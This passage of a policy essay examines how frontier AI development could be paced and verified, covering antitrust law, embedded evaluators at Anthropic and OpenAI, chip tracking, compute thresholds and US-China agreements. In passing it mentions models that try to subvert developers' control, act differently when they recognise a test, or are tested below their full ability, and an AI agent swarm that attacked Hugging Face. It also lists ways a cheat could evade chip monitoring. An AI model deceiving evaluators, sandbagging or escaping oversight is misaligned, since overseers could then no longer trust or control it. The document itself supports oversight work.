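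Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a law that compels companies to stop, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft in September that would let the government block unsafe models. Informal approval from officials is not enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and gone along with it. The White House Accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they later added a speed limit.

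Companies that sell in Europe face a similar rule, and an American exemption would not protect them from a European fine. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and specifically names those that "limit or control" technical development. An agreement can escape the ban if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A 2023 regulation sets out when joint research qualifies, but it does not cover agreements to limit output. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

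### Useful caution or a cartel?

People who want an exemption fear that legal uncertainty prevents even harmless cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. Felstead suggests in Lawfare that they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. This is a guess, and the companies also had trade secrets to protect.

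Competing AI companies have cooperated when it suited them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to catch Chinese rivals extracting results from their models. Asked about that work, the Justice Department's antitrust chief said his team was monitoring AI but was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the debate over an antitrust waiver. The law is a much greater obstacle to agreeing on a limit to the pace of development than to agreeing on common tests.

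Opponents fear that an antitrust exemption could let AI companies form a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for one "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, objected to companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. "They're asking for barriers to entry," he said (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

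Ferguson is right to consider the two requests together. An exemption alone would let the leaders slow down without slowing anyone else. Open-weight developers were only about four months behind in 2026, so customers could soon switch to them, and a pact made for profit would not stay profitable for long. If a law also slowed the challengers, the leaders could keep their position while spending less. Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This would spare small firms, but the rules would start to apply to a challenger just as it began to threaten the leaders.

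Companies have used safety as a pretext before, which is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, but it doesn't show that this request is dishonest. Even the subscribers do not allege in their complaint that the companies' fears are fake. Congress could require government approval of each agreement, set an expiry date, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and preserve the agencies' power to go to court. It could also require companies to spend the time gained on safety, because a pact that merely delayed new models would save them money without making anyone safer.

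## Checking that others are holding back

Even under a lawful agreement to slow down, each company would wonder whether the others were cheating, and it could respond to a breach only after learning of it. Outsiders can check on a company by working inside it, or by counting its chips and finding out what they compute. As of December 2026, the first method is in early trials, and most of the second has only been proposed.

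### People inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, points out that a company may use a model internally for months before customers see it, and that a misaligned model could do harm during that time. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model and responds to problems, which a test of the model alone cannot show. Apollo argues that no test of the finished model could have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Tests before release would also miss a broken promise to slow down, because a company can break one without releasing anything.

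On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can study that evidence and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

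The METR team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

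### What METR could and could not show

METR had already started its most revealing work at Anthropic, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

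METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed rests partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' were.

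These margins are wide for checking whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. If Anthropic had kept a promise to slow down by a fifth, its rate would have fallen from 1.9 to about 1.5 times the old one, which is still within METR's interval. An evaluator using this index could probably catch a company that doubled its speed after promising to hold steady, but not one that went slightly faster than it had promised.

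Access to unreleased models changed the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from a single jump.

METR also found that Anthropic had been surer in public than in private. In the public version of its August Risk Report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),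 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could not have learned any of this from the public version.

The public still has to take most of it on trust. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that this was confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, since rivals could use a company's published methods to accelerate too. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

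### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
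| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; also, by preliminary agreement, its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

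(Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.)

Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI declined, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so OpenAI can keep a finding from the public more easily than from the committee.

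Apollo's terms also cover evidence from conversations with OpenAI staff. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain these limits on what it can publish an essential part of the deal.

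Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than promised. The programme is further limited as a check on pacing because the four assessors examine whether OpenAI's models are aligned and its safeguards work, not how fast the company is progressing. Transluce cannot publish results about the internal models that a company would use to build their successors.

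### Are the evaluators independent?

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to pace, and compares them to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR also has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

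METR's November reports answer part of the complaint Gyges made in September. METR published a figure that undercut its host's own public statement, which an evaluator too friendly to criticise its host would hardly have done. The staffing was modest but not absurd. METR spent about 28 person-weeks at Anthropic, compared with about 40 for INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, which sent about 20 people to a plant for two weeks. But a frontier company changes faster than a nuclear plant and may have a new model every few months.

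The complaint about authority still stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Amodei's outline for a federal law includes embedded evaluators, which would fix this if Congress passed it. Until then, the most an evaluator can do is resign publicly, much like an employee.

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In principle, it could compare the two companies and tell each whether the other was slowing down, without passing on technical secrets. But it would hold the secrets of two competitors, so both would have to trust it completely. If its findings triggered a joint pause, the arrangement would also raise the same antitrust problem as the shared auditor.

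### Why chips can be counted

Evaluators can examine only the sites they know about. A suspicious rival will also want to know whether a company or state has another data centre elsewhere. Researchers who study compute governance, the use of chips and computing time to oversee AI, think hardware is a better way to find out than relying on people.

Chips are easier to track than algorithms because they have to be manufactured and shipped, whereas an algorithm can be emailed. Few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. An inspector can start with these companies and trace the chips to their buyers.

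Large training runs also need many chips at once. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a run of 10²⁶ operations achieves 40% of that speed, it takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so finishing in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Newer chips would need less space and power for the same work, but a site of this kind would still be hard to hide from satellites and the electricity company.

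### From sales records to proofs of computation

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit set out a design that much of the later work builds on. It was meant to let governments check, without reading anyone's code or data, that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run.

To keep anyone from quietly building up a large stock of chips, manufacturers would first report each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report resales. Inspectors would then want to know where each chip is. A trusted server can send a chip a random question and time the reply, which only that chip can give, using a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres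 away. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but cannot make it seem closer.

Next, inspectors would visit data centres to compare serial numbers with the register, look for undeclared chips, and examine the power supply and the cables between machines. The cables matter because chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer customers' questions can work in much smaller groups.

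Shavit's most original proposal is a way to check what a chip has computed. Software built into the chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. The fingerprint is a short string that reveals nothing useful about the weights, but any change to the weights would produce a different one. The company would keep a detailed record of each training run, including its code, its data and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would later pick some chips at random and read their fingerprints. The company would have to show which training run had produced the fingerprinted weights, and the inspector could repeat short stretches of that run to see whether the results matched the record. A company that had trained a forbidden model would have to invent a false record that led to exactly the same weights.

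| Link in the chain | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Sellers' own records and export licences | A shared register that follows chips through resale |
| Location checks | Optional software that Nvidia had built by December 2025 | Compulsory checks on all advanced chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Satellite images, and inspectors in other fields, such as nuclear power | Inspectors with a right to enter AI data centres |
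| Proofs of computation | Features that let a chip prove it is genuine, and laboratory methods for checking training records | Tamper-resistant proofs for whole frontier training runs |

Proofs of computation are the least mature part, because the inspector suspects the chip's owner. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat security features of this kind with equipment costing less than $1,000.

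Later designs therefore rely on several checks at once. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chip, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the hardware, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a breach, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. That chance could be much higher if a state corrupted both its inspectors and its chip supplier. Baker and colleagues also caution that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

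Ben Harack and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They conclude that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, though verifying some would take considerable investment and preparation. The two papers are compatible, since a check that needs no scientific breakthrough may still need years of engineering.

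### How many checks are enough?

Inspectors can't read every record of what a large company's chips did, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share p of the records would expose a breach, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records would expose the breach, an inspector who checks 299 of them has a 95% chance of finding it. That number is almost the same whether the company has a hundred thousand records or a billion. If only 0.1% would expose it, the inspector needs 2,995 checks. An inspector who recognises an incriminating record only half the time needs 598 checks in the 1% case.

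Inspecting a sample of records can reveal a breach only if the breach left records and the company can't predict which ones the inspector will choose. If a site keeps the relevant records in a separate set that inspectors never see, more checks won't find the breach.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) applies similar ideas to promises between companies. Each company would log every job its chips run, including who started it, which chips it used, how long it ran and what data it used. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into categories, including serving customers, safety work and research that makes models more capable. The company would publish the totals for each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's invented example, a company that is not pacing uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities, and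 one that is pacing uses 20%.

Companies would also publish descriptions of some projects they had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest choosing about 30 at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If 10% of the compute classed as unrelated were really going to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including a disguised project. If only 1% were, the chance would be 26%. An auditor would still have to recognize the disguised project as capabilities research.

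Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would look for loopholes. A company could rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the log, or label capabilities research as safety work. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even against determined cheating, and an error that small would hardly hide a change from 66% to 20%. They also want the figures to appear in documents where a false statement carries legal liability, to give chief executives a reason to check their own staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but the company is not bound to keep any particular split.

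### Why compute thresholds wear out

A rule about compute needs a threshold, since nobody wants to inspect every laptop. President Biden's executive order used 10²⁶ operations, and California's 2025 law uses the same number to define a frontier model. The trouble is that better algorithms let a smaller training run achieve the same result. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need

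10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

operations after t years. That is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. In the H100 example, a developer would then need about 900 chips instead of 32,000, and about 1.3 megawatts of power instead of 45. Many organisations could afford that, and a satellite would be unlikely to notice it.

The usual threshold for monitoring compute may already be too high, since Kaplan reported in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models took considerably less. To backslashN, this looked like very bad news for agreements based on monitoring compute. One such plan would let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them, but it fails if a frontier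 model can be trained on a cluster that nobody monitors.

Even if the strongest models used more, a rule that catches only a company's largest model would miss others near the frontier.

METR's assessment supports this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. An inspector who counted only training operations would have missed most of what changed.

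Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but each reduction would cover more parties, and a limit of 900 chips would include universities and ordinary businesses. A better response is to look at a company's total compute as well as its largest training run. Researchers need chips for thousands of experiments, and running a large team of AI agents takes many more. A company that kept every run below 10²⁶ operations would still need an enormous number of chips to compete at the frontier, and those chips can be counted. Dean and Larsen's proposal doesn't depend on the size of any one run, because it divides up all of a company's compute.

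The sixfold figure may also exaggerate what a small hidden site could do. Some of the best algorithms help much more in large runs than in small ones, as Davidson's example showed, and the people running a secret project might not know about the newest methods. Watching large stocks of chips can therefore still slow a race at the frontier, but it offers much less protection against somebody who wants to reproduce today's frontier capabilities two years from now.

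### Hidden sites and old chips

A state that wanted to cheat would probably start with untracked chips. Manufacturers sold millions of AI chips before anyone proposed putting monitoring features in them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. The middle of their range, 140,000, is more than four times the number needed for the 10²⁶ run.

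Inspectors could reconstruct some of the existing stock of chips from sales records, since a fairly small number of cloud companies bought a large share of it. Governments could also offer an amnesty to owners who registered old chips by a certain date. Untracked chips would matter less over time in a race for the frontier. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, all the chips in use today would make up at most a quarter of it after two years. But untracked chips would become more useful to anyone trying to reach a fixed dangerous capability. If algorithms became 36 times as efficient over the same two years, each old chip could do what 36 do now.

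A cheat could also spread a training run across many small sites connected by the internet. Each site would be harder to spot, but slower connections would waste computing time, and more sites would mean more staff who might talk. Defectors, for example, revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The people-based layers in Baker and colleagues' design would probably be more useful against hidden sites than any feature inside a chip.

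### Measuring capabilities instead

If compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, companies could agree to limit capabilities directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to the correct next piece of text, the loss for that piece is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large sample. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely options.

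Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross the next limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

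A company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much better researchers, because loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Two companies' losses can be compared only if both test on the same text in the same way.

Anthropic would rather tie limits to what models can do. Kaplan shows scores on a capabilities index alongside the loss curve, and Amodei's proposed law relies on capability thresholds. Anthropic has also proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they split their compute. The share of research done by AI comes closest to measuring recursive self-improvement.

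A capability limit doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, because it applies to what a model can do, however little compute a company used to train it. But it is easier to game. A company that wanted to appear slow could skip the training that helps models do well on the agreed tests, or test a model without drawing out its full ability, as Anthropic did by accident in its first year of testing. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. And evaluators can't test a model until someone has trained it, so they may discover that a company has crossed a limit only after it happens.

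Capability measures also can't reveal a model that the evaluators don't know exists. Checks on chips are better at finding such models. An auditor who knows how much compute a company owns can ask the company how all of it was used, and embedded evaluators can then test any models this uncovers.

### Secrets and privacy

Every method of checking requires somebody to reveal something valuable. An AI company's advantage may consist of a few ideas that a visiting expert could remember. Its logs contain customers' questions, some medical or legal, and many business customers pay on condition that nobody keeps a copy of what they send.

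Shavit's fingerprints are one answer, because they let a company commit to a record without showing it to anyone. If an inspector later needs to check it, the two sides can rerun part of the training inside the data centre, on a computer that reports only whether the results match. For customers who forbid the storage of their conversations, Dean and Larsen propose logging the time, the chips used and the amount of text, but not the words. That would make it harder for an auditor to tell whether a customer was really the company's own research team.

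Hosts can also vet evaluators and control their computers. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would also help with secrecy, because a rival that distrusted METR could send its own choice of expert to run the same test without having to see the evidence itself.

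Governments have a harder problem, because a device that reports a chip's location to an inspector could also report it to an enemy. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors. A government that could switch off chips abroad would have power over the hospitals and businesses that use them, as well as over AI laboratories. Location checks do not require an off switch, and leaving one out would make them easier to accept. Buyers would still want to examine the chip's design, but Nvidia guards its designs closely.

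## Agreements between states and how they could be enforced

Even before governments can check on one another, a country whose AI companies are ahead can slow them down on its own for a while. How long depends on the size of the lead and how much the companies slow down.

### How long a leader can slow down alone

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, meaning that its rival would need L months at its present speed to reach the leader's current level. If the leader now moves at a fraction f of the rival's speed, the rival gains 1 − f months' worth of progress on it every month. The lead is gone after

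L/(1 − f)

months. A leader that is six months ahead and halves its speed stays ahead for 12 months. If it stops completely, it stays ahead for six, and if it slows by only a fifth, for 30.

In all three cases, the leader has given up six months of progress by the time its rival catches up. A lead of L months therefore allows L months of delay, whether the leader uses it up quickly or slowly. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability. The United States would need a lead that long to gain this time by acting alone.

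Estimates of the gap from late 2026 are much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap is wider for some skills, including cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A leader that slowed to half speed would lose a three-month lead in six months and a seven-month lead in 14.

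These figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The real American lead could be longer, especially now that Anthropic has halted general releases of new frontier models, though Chinese companies can hold models back too.

The lead may also be shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months without anyone slowing down. However, Mozilla promotes open-source software, and Raschka's figures don't show a steady narrowing. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days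 behind in July 2026.

The formula above also assumes that the rival keeps its speed when the leader slows. A rival that copies will slow down as well. Suppose a share c of its progress comes from imitating the leader, and that this part slows in proportion to the leader's own progress. The lead then lasts

L/[(1 − c)(1 − f)]

months. With a three-month lead, half speed and c = 0.5, that is 12 months instead of six, and the leader gains six months of delay instead of three. To gain a full year from the same lead, three-quarters of the rival's progress would have to come from copying.

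Nobody has measured c, but it is presumably above zero, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working together to stop Chinese companies from extracting results from their models. A rival can keep learning from models already on the market, though, so an American slowdown would take time to affect it. An American government that wanted a delay of a year or more would therefore probably need China to slow down too.

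### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of the meeting. The concession was small, because neither military wanted a machine to make that decision, and the statement provided no way to check compliance.

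The next written agreement followed Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

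Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Even so, if a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese computers, an American official could use the channel to quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

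The evidence from their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, is weaker because the most striking claim comes from an interview with one official. Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

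"Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on, so if the two leaders did agree, they may have meant different things.

Trump and Xi disagreed openly about regulation at Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remain.

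These agreements set up ways for the two countries to talk, but none limits how fast either country develops AI. Talking could later help them negotiate a limit.

### Declarations on military AI

Larger groups of states have also made mostly voluntary promises about military AI. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states endorsed, though China did not. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China declined to sign.

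Since 2014, states have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. The talks are held under a weapons convention whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block a treaty. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations.

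These declarations and talks concern how armies use AI, so a state could honour all of them and still train stronger models as fast as its chips allowed.

### How Chinese officials and researchers answered calls for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei asked democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the world. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the warning about China by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*, which has the same title as the employees' statement.

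Two weeks later, after the Washington summit, Guo was friendlier. Asked whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally, he said that China was willing to keep talking through it and other channels, but that the UN should be the main one (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A spokesperson's words are poor evidence of what a government would accept in private, but Guo's suggest that China objects less to safety rules than to rules designed to keep it behind.

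In June, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a verified pause, five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave a fuller Chinese view in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They note that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock-market listing three days before it raised the idea, and that it released two new models five days after. They also point out that Anthropic's two limits on military use mainly protect Americans. For instance, the company refuses to help with mass surveillance inside the United States, but not abroad. This gives a Chinese reader strong reason to doubt that Anthropic's idea of safety includes China's safety.

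The researchers also give three practical objections to a pause. Companies can train models secretly in private data centres, models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated, and thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers could carry on outside any pact. The last objection is weaker for the most advanced models, because few of those developers have enough chips to compete in training them. The researchers accept that a pause would need both the United States and China, but write that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities".

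Their article ends with an example showing that governments are not always too slow. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from the two models the company had released three days before. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from every customer. The order restricted access, not training, and was aimed at foreigners rather than at danger in general. But it shows that a government with the legal power can act on a model within days.

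### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete proposal for a halt. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and they believe nobody is on track to solve alignment in time. They want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. People could keep using today's AI in the meantime.

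The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing executive council. Other states would have to join or face pressure, because a halt by a few countries would last only until someone else caught up. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years.

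The main limits concern the number of operations used to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Free |

The treaty's limit on training is low enough to ban models like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and is 100 times lower than the threshold in California's law. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

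To make the limits enforceable, the coalition would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more computing power elsewhere than 16 H100 chips provide, an amount worth about $500,000 in 2025. At the practical H100 speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore keep its own machines, but they would be too slow to break the ban in any useful time.

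Intelligence agencies and police forces would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, to check whether their owners were training new models or only running existing ones. The coalition would meanwhile develop tamper-resistant devices that could do some of this monitoring, so that owners could use their chips more freely and with fewer inspections.

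A determined cheat could still train a model with few chips. At the same speed, about 320 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in three months, and they would cost around $10 million at the 2025 price. The middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is more than 400 times as many. But one such run would produce a model well below the 2026 frontier. A cheat who wanted to reach the frontier would need many more chips and experiments, and so would be easier to find.

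Better algorithms are a greater threat to the limits, so the draft also restricts research. It would ban work that advances frontier AI or helps people get around the inspections. Scher and colleagues want these bans to be as narrow as possible and compare them to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. The comparison is imperfect, because a programmer can test a new training method on a few ordinary chips. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 could produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-R1, which the draft's limits would have prevented a year earlier.

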